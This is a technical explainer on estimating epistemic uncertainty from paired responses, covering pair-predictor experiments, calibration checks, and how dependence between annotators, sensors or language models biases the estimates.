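In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately undertrained an ensemble of 20 networks by giving them only 24 examples. The ensemble's reported variance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. Correcting the estimates with 20,000 inputs, each with two responses, raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04. The correction used about 800 times as many inputs as the training did. The experiment shows that the correction can work, but anyone with that much data would normally use it to train a better model.

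The third experiment shows why the size of the variance matters, not only the ranking. A simulated clinic must decide which borderline patients to refer to a specialist panel, at a cost of 0.06 per patient. All have a predicted risk of about 50%. For most, the true risk really is about 50%, and a referral is not worth its cost. The others have a hidden subtype that makes their true risk about 12% or 88%, and referring one of them brings an average gain of about 0.23 after the cost. The uncorrected variance for this group was about 0.06, compared with a true value of about 0.145. The uncorrected scores ranked the patients correctly but underestimated the gain, at about 0.06. A clinic that required a gain of at least 0.1 would have referred almost nobody. After the correction, the clinic's results closely followed those of an ideal rule that knew every patient's true risk.

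The last experiment used real responses, from a public data set in which 20 workers had judged the sentiment of each of 300 texts about the weather. The task was to find texts on which two new workers would disagree. When 5% of the texts could be audited, second-order Platt scaling found 46.4 disagreements per 100 audited texts. A version that corrected only the mean found 30.9, and the remaining methods found about 26. With perfect knowledge, the figure would have been 49.8. These results are favorable to the method because the scores did not come from a real model. The researchers constructed them so that the mean and the second number were useless separately but informative together. The experiment shows that the correction can extract such information from real human disagreement, but not that ordinary models' scores contain it.

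### A check that needs only single responses

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a different test, called epistemic calibration, which needs only one response per input. It applies to an ensemble, or to any other model that produces a distribution over probabilities. The test groups inputs for which the ensemble's members make the same set of predictions, and measures how often the response is "yes" in each group. The ensemble passes if, in each group, the average squared distance between the members' predictions and this frequency equals the variance of the predictions.

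This checks the mean rather than the variance. The average squared distance between the frequency and the members' predictions always equals the variance of those predictions plus the squared gap between the frequency and their average, so it equals the variance exactly when that gap is zero. Hoarau proves this equivalence, and also that the spread of an ensemble that passes the check gives no information about the response beyond what the mean provides.

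This test can miss a wrong variance, as the coin boxes show. Suppose half the ensemble's members predict a 90% chance of heads for every coin and half predict 10%. Their average prediction of 50% matches the frequency of heads in both boxes, so the ensemble passes on both, but its reported variance of 0.16 is correct only for the mixed box. If all the members instead predict 50%, the ensemble again passes on both, but its variance of zero is correct only for the fair box. The test cannot distinguish the boxes because single tosses from them have the same distribution.

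It can still reveal an ensemble whose average is wrong for particular patterns of disagreement, which an ordinary calibration test would miss. In Hoarau's experiments, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) had the largest error among the methods designed to produce such distributions. On a simple artificial problem, its error fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. Bayesian logistic regression did almost perfectly on that problem, where a straight line separates the classes well, but poorly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did comparatively well on CIFAR-10. A low error suggests that the average prediction is sound, but it is not evidence that the model has separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

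### What held-out pairs cannot cover

Jiménez and colleagues, in the February 2026 version of their position paper, call current epistemic estimation methods "fundamentally incomplete" for two reasons. Ensembles make a systematic error when they smooth over a pattern, and most methods capture only part of the variation between possible models. An ensemble's members start from different random points but train on the same data set, so their disagreement does not show how the predictions would have changed with different data. To measure the missing part, the researchers drew 20 data sets from a known process and trained 10 networks on each. The variation among these 200 networks clearly exceeded the estimate from an ordinary ensemble of 10. The other methods they tested also underestimated it.

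Residual products address much of this criticism. They measure the distance between the truth and the specific model in use, so they include systematic error as well as error from an unlucky data set or starting point, though they don't show which of these is responsible. The paper argues that a complete account is unattainable because the methods have no access to the true distribution. That is right for a single input and for methods that use only one response per input, but too pessimistic about averages over groups of inputs with two responses each.

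Jiménez and colleagues conclude that such estimates suit high-stakes decisions only if users fully understand their limits. They recommend checking for systematic error on held-out data, using several methods together and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Treating them as lower bounds is risky as a general rule, because the evidential network that Johnson and colleagues tested gave a high epistemic estimate where it had fitted the data well.

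Their list of sources of epistemic uncertainty also includes a change in the data between training and use, and held-out pairs don't protect against this. The residual identity holds for every input, but the correction depends on an average over the held-out inputs. Suppose nine tenths of the held-out coins come from the fair box and one tenth from the mixed box, and the model predicts 50% for all of them. The average squared error is 0.016. For a guaranteed coverage of 80%, the corrected interval runs from about 22% to 78%. It contains the true probability of every coin from the fair box but none from the mixed box, so its actual coverage is 90%. If the next delivery comes entirely from the mixed box, the coverage drops to zero, and nothing in the model's outputs reveals the change.

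The same thing can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, when a chatbot's users start asking about a new subject, or when the inputs stay the same but the respondents change, which alters p(y|x) itself. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that uncertainty about the domain should count as a third source, in addition to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Detecting unfamiliar inputs can only partly replace collecting new response pairs, because some inputs far from the training data are easy to predict and some close to it are hard.

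The check works again once new response pairs are collected in the new setting. The residual products can be computed without knowing the model's training data, so a hospital could collect second opinions on its own scans and recalculate the correction factor without retraining the model. Until it has enough second opinions, it has to rely on a correction estimated from other patients.

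## How accurate have the estimates been in experiments?

In 2024, Johnson and colleagues tried the pair predictor on three tasks: labelling photographs, answering questions about the digits of π and finding a path past a frozen lake. These were first demonstrations on small models, the largest with 85 million parameters. The closest follow-up studies did not repeat the experiments on larger models. Foglia and colleagues adapted the method to numerical measurements, and Ciosek and colleagues used paired labels to correct variance estimates from other sources.

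### Photographs with at least 50 labels each

CIFAR-10H is a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. At least 50 people labelled each photograph, and the task is to predict what share of them chose each label. With so many labels per photograph, researchers can measure how wrong each predicted probability is and compare that error with the model's estimate of it.

The researchers trained the networks first on 50,000 other photographs with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested them on the other half. At every training step, they drew two labels per image at random. The pair predictors learned to predict both labels jointly, while the other methods treated them as separate examples, so every method learned from the same kind of data. The researchers tuned each method for accurate label shares and never for accurate variances, because someone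 with ordinary data could not measure how accurate the variances were.

They compared the pair predictors with five other ways to estimate the epistemic variance:

- A plain network reports p̂(1 − p̂), which is correct only if everyone would give the same label to the same image.
- An ensemble of eight plain networks reports how much its members' predictions vary.
- An evidential network reports the variance of the distribution over probabilities that it outputs.
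- An SNGP network has a last layer that approximates a Gaussian process, and it reports the variance of that process.
- An epinet adds a small network with a random extra input, and reports how much the predictions change with that input.

One pair predictor used the plain architecture. The other used the SNGP architecture but took its variance from the predicted pairs.

The main measure is the second-order calibration error, which here means the gap between the reported variance and the actual squared error of the predicted probability. Ciosek and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity.

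1. For each image and class, multiply the residuals of two different labels, and average over all pairs of labels. Fifty labels give 1,225 pairs. This average estimates the squared error without counting the noise in the labels.
2. Sort the 50,000 combinations of image and class by reported variance, and divide them into 100 equal bins.
3. In each bin, find the gap between the average reported variance and the average squared error.
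4. Average the gaps and multiply by ten, so that the result is a total over the ten classes.

The table gives averages over eight training runs, for the original task and for a harder one.

| Method | Calibration error | Reported variance | Squared error | Calibration error, harder task | Reported variance, harder task | Squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.521 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
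| Ensemble | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.134 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.377 | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.112 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair predictor, plain | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair predictor, SNGP | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

A method that always reported zero variance would have a calibration error equal to its squared error. The ensemble's calibration error of 0.039 is only about a quarter below its squared error, and SNGP's 0.048 is barely below its own. The ensemble's calibration error equals its squared error minus its reported variance (0.053 − 0.014), which is possible only if the reported variance was too low in practically every bin.

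The fairest comparison is between the two SNGP networks. Both classified 94.9% of the images correctly and had a squared error of 0.052, but using pairs lowered the calibration error from 0.048 to 0.009. With the plain architecture, the pair predictor was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network (93.6% against 93.9%), and its reported variance was about a quarter too low.

The evidential network's 0.377 comes mostly from poor predictions. When people disagreed about a few labels, the penalty in its loss pushed it towards giving all ten labels similar probabilities, including labels that nobody had chosen. Its squared error was therefore eight times the ensemble's. Its formula also limits the variance for any class to about 0.023, which is too low to match errors of that size.

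### What happened when the task became harder

For the harder version, Johnson and colleagues added aleatoric uncertainty by splitting each class into three arbitrary sub-classes, so a clear picture of a dog might be labeled "dog-1", "dog-2" or "dog-3" at random. They also shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, except for a border four pixels wide. A network could in principle learn to undo the shuffle, so it adds only epistemic uncertainty.

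The ensemble's squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its reported variance stayed at 0.014. As with the mixed box of coins, its members lacked the same information and made largely similar predictions. Its ordinary calibration error also stayed at about 0.03, so neither figure reflected how much worse the ensemble had become at the task. The SNGP pair predictor's squared error rose by a similar amount, to 0.150, but its reported variance also rose, to 0.153.

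The researchers also tested each change separately, but with only one training run per method. With the sub-classes alone, the pair predictors had calibration errors of 0.009 and 0.010, not much lower than SNGP's 0.017 and the ensemble's 0.020. The gap narrowed partly because the sub-classes reduce squared error. If a model gives "dog" a probability that is wrong by d, the sub-classes share this error, and the sum of their squared errors is on average only half of d². The squared errors of every method except the evidential network therefore fell by roughly half, which limited how wrong those methods could be.

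With the shuffled pixels alone, the ensemble's variance was 0.028, while its squared error was 0.289. The SNGP pair predictor still had the lowest calibration error, at 0.029. But the plain network (0.051) did slightly better than the plain pair predictor (0.056), because it assumes that everyone gives the same label, which is nearly true here. Ahdritz and colleagues, who also used CIFAR-10H, found that the labels have an average entropy of only 0.17, far below that of a coin toss. The same assumption failed badly with the sub-classes, where the plain network's calibration error was 0.540.

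### Limits of the photograph results

The experiment does not show how well the method works with exactly two labels per image. In the second stage of training, the pair predictors went through the CIFAR-10H images 30 or 50 times. Each pass used a new random pair from an image's 50 or more labels, so the predictors learned from dozens of labels per image.

A low calibration error also does not prove that a method can identify the images it has learned badly. A method that reported the same variance for every image and class would score close to zero if that variance equalled the average squared error. The pair predictors' estimates did follow the change in difficulty on the harder task, which is somewhat reassuring, but that result compares whole data sets rather than individual images.

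A later benchmark, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), also tests the ranking of images. It compares fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, partly by how well each method's epistemic estimates rank the images by regret, the loss that a perfect prediction would have avoided. Active learning, in which a model uses its epistemic estimates to choose which examples people should label next, is a popular indirect test of those estimates. In the benchmark, success at active learning depended much more on having a small regret than on ranking the regret well, which is a reason to distrust that test.

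The figures for the pair predictors come from networks trained with the penalty on negative eigenvalues, which in this experiment was ten times the sum of their squares. Without the penalty, the networks sometimes overfitted this small data set and produced negative variance estimates.

### True and false statements about π

The π experiment applied the method to text. Its model was a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, but with only 19 million parameters. The training answers were true statements from the researchers' grammar. The model learned the early digits of π, which came up most often, but had to guess many of the later ones.

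After training, Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements from the model about each of the first 3,000 digits, or 360,000 in total. At each step they excluded words with a probability below 0.5%. They then used the grammar to check which statements were true. Every false statement is a statistical hallucination, because the grammar never produces one and so the model never saw one during training.

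The researchers grouped the statements by confidence ratio and compared each group's hallucination rate with the theoretical limit, 1 minus the ratio. For ratios below 1, the rate was generally slightly below the limit. The two were this close partly because the grammar nearly meets the condition for an exact bound, whereas answers to ordinary questions rarely do.

They also used the ratio as a filter, keeping the statements with ratios closest to 1, and compared it with three alternatives:

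- the total probability of the statement;
- its average log-probability per word, which avoids penalising long statements;
- the number of equivalent statements among 10 or 120 samples for the same digit.

For the same number of statements kept, the ratio gave a similar or lower hallucination rate than the alternatives.

The comparison with counting equivalent statements depends on how equivalence is defined. The researchers' lookup table matched "That is three" with "Sure, it's the number 3", but not with a statement about how the digit is spelled. Based on the grammar, when the model has learned a digit, about 15 of 120 samples should spell it out, and all of them should be true. When it has not, about 11 of 120 should say that the digit is even, which is wrong half the time. Group size barely separates the two kinds of statement, but their confidence ratios should be about 1 for the spelling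 statements and 0.5 for the "even" statements. A looser definition that grouped all compatible statements might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

Counting equivalent statements works with a model trained on single responses but requires many samples for each question. The ratio requires training on paired responses, but the model then only has to score each statement twice.

### Ratios far above 1

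Ratios above 1 are a sign of miscalibration, but most statements with ratios between 1 and 2 were true, so small excesses were fairly harmless. Most statements with extremely large ratios were wrong. For example, the statement "That's spelled E two", about digit 2,506, had a ratio of about 4,900.

Such statements arise when random sampling picks an improbable word. This malformed statement had a probability of 0.0013% as a first response. Once it had appeared, the probability that the model would repeat it was less than three in a billion, because the model usually corrected the mistake in its second response. Its two predictions were therefore not equally good, but calibration on pairs requires both to rest on the same knowledge of the digit. In ordinary cases the model used the first response well. For digits it had not learned, its second response almost always agreed with the first, even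 when the first was false.

To exclude these outliers, the two-sided threshold accepts a response only if its ratio is within β of 1. When a filter with only a lower limit on the ratio was made very strict, it kept only the outliers and had a high hallucination rate.

The two-sided threshold also rejects some true statements. "Sure, that's spelled E I G H T" is true of digit 236, which the model had learned, but its ratio was about 1.16, so a filter with β = 0.05 rejects it. Johnson and colleagues also tried two alternatives, counting every ratio above 1 as 1 or replacing it with its reciprocal. The theory gives no reason to prefer any of these repairs, because it assumes that ratios never exceed 1.

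Outliers also ruin averages. If one of 120 statements has a ratio of 15,000, the average ratio is above 100 and the bound on the hallucination rate becomes negative, which is meaningless. After removing the outliers, the researchers averaged the ratio over blocks of 40 neighbouring digits, and these averages closely followed the share of true statements.

### Paths past a frozen lake

The third experiment tests whether the ratio can prevent unsafe actions. A traveller has to reach a goal on the far side of a lake that covers nine squares of a grid. One of these squares is unsafe, and its position changes between episodes. Crossing the centre of the lake earns 20 points and walking around it earns 19. The experts choose among routes at random, favouring those with higher rewards, but they always know where the unsafe square is and never step on it.

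A transformer with 85 million parameters learned to imitate pairs of expert paths. Both experts in a pair avoided the same unsafe lake square. The model's input showed this square in half of the episodes. In the other half, the input marked every lake square with a question mark, although the experts still knew which one to avoid.

An ordinary imitator would learn that experts often cross the lake, and would sometimes walk onto the unsafe square when that square was hidden from it. Johnson and colleagues instead applied rejection sampling and constrained search, accepting only paths with a ratio within 0.05 of 1. When the unsafe square was visible, both methods behaved much like ordinary sampling and search, and the most probable path crossed the lake. When the square was hidden, they rejected paths across the lake and kept those around it.

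The bound on hallucinations explains the rejections. If each of the nine squares is equally likely to be unsafe, then in a third of cases the experts would never take a path through three of them. A calibrated model must therefore give that path a ratio of at most 0.67. Even a path that touches only one lake square is limited to 0.89, which is below the required 0.95.

A path around the lake can fail the test because experts may choose it more often when the unsafe square blocks a good crossing, and that variation lowers its ratio. For the ratio to reach 0.95, the typical variation in the path's true probability as the unsafe square moves can be no more than about 23% of its average. The safe paths that the rules kept evidently met this condition. But even when the unsafe square was visible, the strict threshold occasionally rejected a safe path.

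The researchers describe this experiment as a proof of concept. They show sampled paths but report no measured accident rate, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it would fail.

### Tests on numerical measurements

Foglia and colleagues began with artificial data. The true mean was x sin x for x between −6 and 6, and the noise was strongest at x = 0 and decreased on both sides. They trained a small network on 1,000 triples of an input and two responses. Its total variance peaked at x = 0, like the noise, but its covariance was large only outside the range of the training data. They gave a second network the same response twice instead of two independent ones. Its covariance also peaked at x = 0, so its estimate of epistemic uncertainty wrongly included noise.

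The covariance estimates stayed about the same when the test was repeated with three noise levels, the highest three times the lowest. This supports the claim that noise does not affect the estimates, but it does not show that they are the right size, because the only large values occurred in regions without data, where the theory gives no guarantee.

The wind-tunnel test used lift and drag measurements from a model wing. The network was trained on data from four air speeds between 7.3 and 14.1 metres per second, with the wing tilted by up to 11 degrees either way. The test speed was 4.7 metres per second, slower than anything in training.

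The last test used recordings of drone propellers in an anechoic room, which absorbs echoes. The recordings covered 780 combinations of blade number, rotation speed and microphone angle. The researchers split each recording in half to get two responses, and the network predicted the strength of five peaks in the sound. The propellers had up to five blades, and the researchers held all the two-blade propellers out of training in one version of the test and all the three-blade propellers in another.

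The next table gives averages over five runs. R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect.

| Held-out data | R², training | R², held out | Covariance, training | Covariance, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing at a lower air speed | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.0009 | 0.0117 |
| Two-blade propellers | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| Three-blade propellers | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.026 | 0.040 |

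The covariance rose whenever the predictions became worse. It rose less for three blades than for two, which makes sense because three lies between blade numbers that the network was trained on. For the wing, the average covariance rose more than twelvefold, but the spread across runs (0.0098) was almost as large as the average.

The covariance ranked the two-blade and three-blade propellers correctly, but it seems to have been much too small. The figures are in standardised units, so we can check this roughly by assuming that the held-out measurements vary about as much as the training ones. For two blades, the unexplained share of the variation rose by 0.20, from 0.03 to 0.23, while the covariance rose by only 0.03. For three blades, the increases were 0.08 and 0.013. In both cases the covariance accounts for only about a sixth of the additional error, so anyone who used it as an error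 bar would have been far too confident.

Foglia and colleagues report the absolute value of the covariance because, they argue, only its magnitude indicates epistemic uncertainty. That choice is hard to defend, because a negative value indicates miscalibration and taking the absolute value makes it look like a valid estimate. They also did not test an ensemble or any other competing method, so their results cannot show whether paired responses did better.

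Pair predictors may not reliably produce large covariances on unfamiliar inputs. Johnson and colleagues argue that a high covariance is a sign of epistemic uncertainty even on these inputs, because independent responses cannot produce it. That argument is sound, but it does not show that a low covariance means low epistemic uncertainty. In their one-dimensional test, the pair predictor was overconfident outside the range of its training data. They suggest combining pair prediction with a method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, as they did with the SNGP architecture.

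## What must be independent, and what goes wrong when it is not?

A high covariance between two responses is a sign of epistemic uncertainty only if nothing but the input links them. The method therefore assumes that, given the input, the two responses are independent and identically distributed:

p(y1, y2|x) = p(y1|x) × p(y2|x),

with the same distribution p(y|x) in both factors.

The two responses must be independent given the input itself, not given only what the model knows about it. Two tosses of one coin from the mixed box are independent once we know the coin. If we know only the box, their correlation is 0.64, because a head on one toss makes it more likely that the coin favours heads. Johnson and colleagues rely on this difference. If the model has anything to learn, the two responses are dependent given the group, and their covariance measures the size of that dependence.

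According to *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), researchers who work with crowd labels commonly treat all the labels for an example as samples from one distribution. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) assumes that labellers are independent given the input but allows each of them a different distribution. Both assumptions can hold if annotators are chosen at random. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a label from a randomly chosen annotator is a draw from the pool's distribution, which is the weighted average of the annotators' own distributions. Two responses can therefore be identically distributed even when one comes from a cautious doctor and the other from a bold one, provided that the doctor is chosen at random, separately for each response.

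### How dependence changes the estimate

Suppose the two responses are dependent given the input x, with conditional covariance c(x). For yes-or-no responses, we can derive the resulting error in three steps.

1. If p(x) is the true probability of a yes, the probability of two yeses is p(x)² + c(x), by the definition of covariance.
2. A calibrated pair predictor outputs the group average, which is the average of p(x)² plus the average of c(x).
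3. The pair covariance subtracts the square of the average of p(x), which leaves

reported variance = epistemic variance + average of c(x).

This is a case of the law of total covariance. Foglia and colleagues use the same law for numerical responses, where the last term is zero "by construction" because they assume independence. A better network or more data would not remove the error, since the derivation already assumes perfect calibration.

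In the fair box, the model has nothing to learn. If the second toss copies the first 20% of the time, the chance of a second head after a first is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The probability of two heads is then 0.30 instead of 0.25, so the model's estimated variance is 0.05 and its confidence ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. These figures imply that its prediction is typically off by 22 percentage points and that up to 17% of its answers could be hallucinations, even though the prediction is exactly right for every coin.

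In general, copying at a rate r adds r × p(1 − p) to the reported variance for each coin, so it relabels a fraction r of the aleatoric variance as epistemic. The mixed box has less noise, so 20% copying raises its reported variance only from 0.16 to 0.178. The error is largest for noisy inputs, where a single probability is least informative about the model's epistemic uncertainty.

Checking the estimate against held-out pairs doesn't reveal the error if those pairs come from the same procedure. When responses are dependent, the product of the two residuals averages (p − p̂)² + c(x). For the fair box with copying, this average is 0.05, which matches the wrong estimate.

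### Negative dependence hides ignorance

Positive dependence widens the intervals and lowers the confidence ratios, so the resulting errors are at least conservative, but negative dependence can cancel real epistemic variance.

In a hypothetical clinic, the same two doctors, a specialist and a trainee, give an opinion on every scan, and a clerk enters their opinions in random order. The specialist recommends a cast 90% of the time for half the scans and 10% of the time for the other half. The trainee can't read scans and recommends a cast half the time for either kind. A randomly chosen opinion therefore favours a cast 70% of the time for one kind of scan and 30% for the other. The model can't distinguish the two kinds and predicts 50% for both, so the epistemic variance is 0.2², or 0.04.

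Yet all four combinations are equally common, just as they are for tosses from the fair box, because the trainee agrees with the specialist half the time whatever the scan shows. The model's estimated variance is zero and its confidence ratio is 1, although its prediction is off by 20 percentage points for every scan. The average of c(x) is −0.04 because the clerk never enters two opinions from the same doctor.

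A larger pool almost removes this problem. If the two responses come from different annotators in a pool of N, c(x) is −1/(N − 1) times the variance between annotators. For a pool of 50 doctors, half like the specialist and half like the trainee, c(x) is only about −0.0008.

### The sampling procedure defines the input

Whether c(x) is an error depends on what we count as the input. Johnson and colleagues treat the input as whatever information makes the two responses independent and identically distributed, even if the model receives only part of it. Under this definition, anything the two respondents share is part of the input, so a model that lacks it has epistemic uncertainty, while whatever varies independently between them is noise.

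Suppose half of a company's labelling sessions use strict guidelines and half use lenient ones. Annotators call a borderline scan abnormal 20% of the time under the strict guidelines and 80% of the time under the lenient ones. The model is not given the guidelines and predicts 50%. If both labels for a scan come from the same session, their covariance is 0.3², or 0.09, which reflects the model's lack of information about the guidelines. If the labels come from two sessions chosen at random, the covariance is zero. The correct value is 0.09 if the input includes the guidelines and zero if it is the scan alone.

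With single responses, the choice between these two inputs would change neither the data nor the calibrated prediction. Pairs let a researcher set the boundaries of the input "by example rather than by assumption", which Johnson and colleagues consider a strength. In their frozen-lake task, the unsafe square that both experts avoided was part of the input even when it was hidden from the model. If each expert had faced a different unsafe square, the square's position would have counted as noise, and the confidence ratio would not have indicated that crossing was unsafe.

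This is a strength only if someone has chosen the boundary deliberately. It makes sense to count a shared factor as knowable if a better model or a further question could supply it, as with the guidelines. That doesn't apply to copied tosses, because the only shared factor behind the 0.05 in the fair box is the result of the first toss, which no model could learn in advance.

The table applies the rule to common sources of pairs.

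| Source of the pair | Shared, so it counts as knowable | Different, so it counts as noise |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator asked twice | Personal opinions, habits and any memory of the first answer | Slips and changes of mind |
| Two annotators from a large pool | What the whole pool knows or believes | Individual opinions and habits |
| Two annotators who confer | Also whatever they settle by talking | What they still disagree about |
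| Two sensor readings in one session | The set-up and slow disturbances | Fast disturbances |
| Two separate samples from one language model | The prompt and the model's weights | The random choice of words |

### Pairs from people

One person's answers can be much more alike than two people's. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some of the pairs again with the texts in reverse order, and no rating moved by more than one point. Different annotators agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. If each input had its own annotator who answered twice, much of that annotator's taste would count as something the model should be able to predict.

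A delay between two responses may weaken the link between them for some parts of the response and not for others. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader segment three Sumerian myths and label the segments, then repeat the task months later. The reader cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently.

When a label is given can matter as much as who gives it. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. The second-round scores therefore seem to have shared some influence besides the texts.

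Conferring breaks the independence assumption more plainly. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled the logical relation between two sentences for 500 items. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 at first, 0.50 after they had checked their own labels and 0.69 after they had checked one another's. Annotators can correct mistakes in their own labels without making those labels depend on anyone else's. Checking one another's may also improve the labels, but they are then no longer separate draws, so a pair of them can be less suitable for separating the two kinds of uncertainty even if each label is more accurate.

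The cause of high agreement is sometimes less clear. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports kappa, another agreement score that corrects for chance. It was 0.98 for tweets whose annotators all responded within a minute of each other, and about 0.65 when the responses were more than a day apart. We would expect a score as high as 0.98 from people working together. But the widely spaced labels came mostly from later batches, so tired annotators or harder tweets could also explain the gap.

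Annotators with the same training need not break the independence assumption. If everyone in the pool learned from the same manual, the manual and its mistakes are a fixed part of the process that p(y|x) describes, so they add no covariance between responses. But if the manual misdescribes a fracture, a model that predicts the annotators' responses perfectly will have no epistemic uncertainty and still be wrong about the fracture.

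### Pairs from instruments

Successive sensor readings share errors from anything that changes slowly, such as temperature or a drifting zero point. For the parcels that weigh 8 kg or 12 kg, two readings should have a covariance of 4. Suppose a draught affects both readings equally and accounts for half of the scale's error variance of 1. The covariance is then 4.5, which overstates the model's epistemic uncertainty about the parcels.

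Foglia and colleagues drew their wind-tunnel readings at random from ten seconds of data, so two readings were on average about three seconds apart, whereas consecutive readings are a thousandth of a second apart. This keeps brief fluctuations out of the covariance, but not an error in setting the wing's angle, which would last for the whole run.

### Pairs from language models

Two samples from one language model satisfy the independence assumption almost perfectly if the model generates each from the same prompt, with fresh random numbers and without the other sample in its context. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest using such samples for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" that can generate any number of responses. But p(y|x) is then the teacher's distribution, so a student with no epistemic uncertainty predicts the teacher's distribution of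 responses, including its mistakes.

Samples from several different models might seem closer to the opinions of independent experts. The evidence is discouraging:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, although random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.
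- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

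Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged the logical relation between the sentences in 1,000 pairs, each of which 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

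All of these studies measure correlation across questions, which can arise even when responses are independent given the input. Kohli, for example, simulated human panels by drawing ten labels for each item from that item's label distribution. The draws were independent given the item, yet the panels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, because some items mislead people more often than others. The human figures therefore can't show whether real annotators influence one another.

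The main problem with a pool of models is that p(y|x) becomes the share of models that give each answer. The pairs are still valid if someone picks a model at random for each response. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 items, and on 29 of these their answer differed from the human majority's. A perfect pair predictor for this pool would have no epistemic uncertainty about any of the 319, including those 29.

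Mixing model families helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used simple classifiers to label claims as true or false from the internal activations of 15 models. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims labeled true for both models fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for cross-family pairs, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs of models all came from different companies.

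### Can pairs reveal their own dependence?

Pairs can reveal some kinds of dependence. If the responses are independent given the input, the table of observed pair frequencies must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, apart from sampling error. An asymmetric table, with "cat, dog" more common than "dog, cat", means the two responses have different distributions. A negative eigenvalue means no mixture of independent pairs could have produced the table.

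Deleting duplicate answers from a data set can be detected this way, because it makes every diagonal cell of the table zero. The eigenvalues then add up to zero, so at least one must be negative. The test has to use observed frequencies, because a negative eigenvalue in a network's predictions may indicate only miscalibration.

For yes-or-no responses, a negative eigenvalue is equivalent to a negative covariance. The test therefore detects negative dependence only when it is larger in magnitude than the epistemic variance. The clinic's two doctors would pass the test because their covariance is zero.

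Positive dependence between two yes-or-no responses can't be distinguished from ignorance, because independent tosses of a coin drawn at random from a box can produce the same table. The probability μ of a yes and the correlation ρ determine any calibrated table of this kind. In a box that reproduces it, a fraction ρμ of the coins always land heads, a fraction ρ(1 − μ) always land tails, and the rest land heads with probability μ.

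For the fair box with 20% copying, this recipe gives a box in which 10% of the coins have two heads, 10% have two tails and 80% are fair. Independent tosses from that box give two heads with probability 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.30, the same as copied tosses of fair coins. No test that uses only the pairs can distinguish the two cases. The same recipe works for copying with any number of labels.

Evidence about whether the responses are independent has to come from outside the pairs. One check is to show a single input to many separate pairs of respondents. Because p(y|x) is then fixed, the covariance between the two responses should be zero, and any difference from zero beyond sampling error comes from dependence. If responses to the input split evenly between two answers and one respondent copies the other 20% of the time, the expected covariance is 0.05, and 200 pairs would measure it with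 a standard error of about 0.017.

Comparing pairs of responses from the same session with pairs from different sessions also helps. If inputs were randomly assigned to the two kinds of pair, the difference in covariance is the session's contribution. The tweets offer a similar comparison, but how far apart the annotators worked was not randomized.

Logic can also expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". Two models that accept both claims must share an error, so this check works without knowing which claim is true. When the researchers used the models' text answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could certify that at least 11% were. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

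### What a decoding rule may use

Another independence condition applies when the model is in use. Both the decoding rule and the choice of which inputs get a response may depend on the input only through the pair predictor's outputs.

Like the interval in the trick coin example, the hallucination bound fails when someone selects inputs using information that the model lacks. Suppose a response is impossible for 4 of the 100 scans in a group and equally probable for the other 96. Its confidence ratio is 0.96, and the bound of 4% is exact. Now suppose doctors consult the model only about the ten scans that puzzle them, and these include all four. The hallucination rate is then 40%, although the model's outputs haven't changed.

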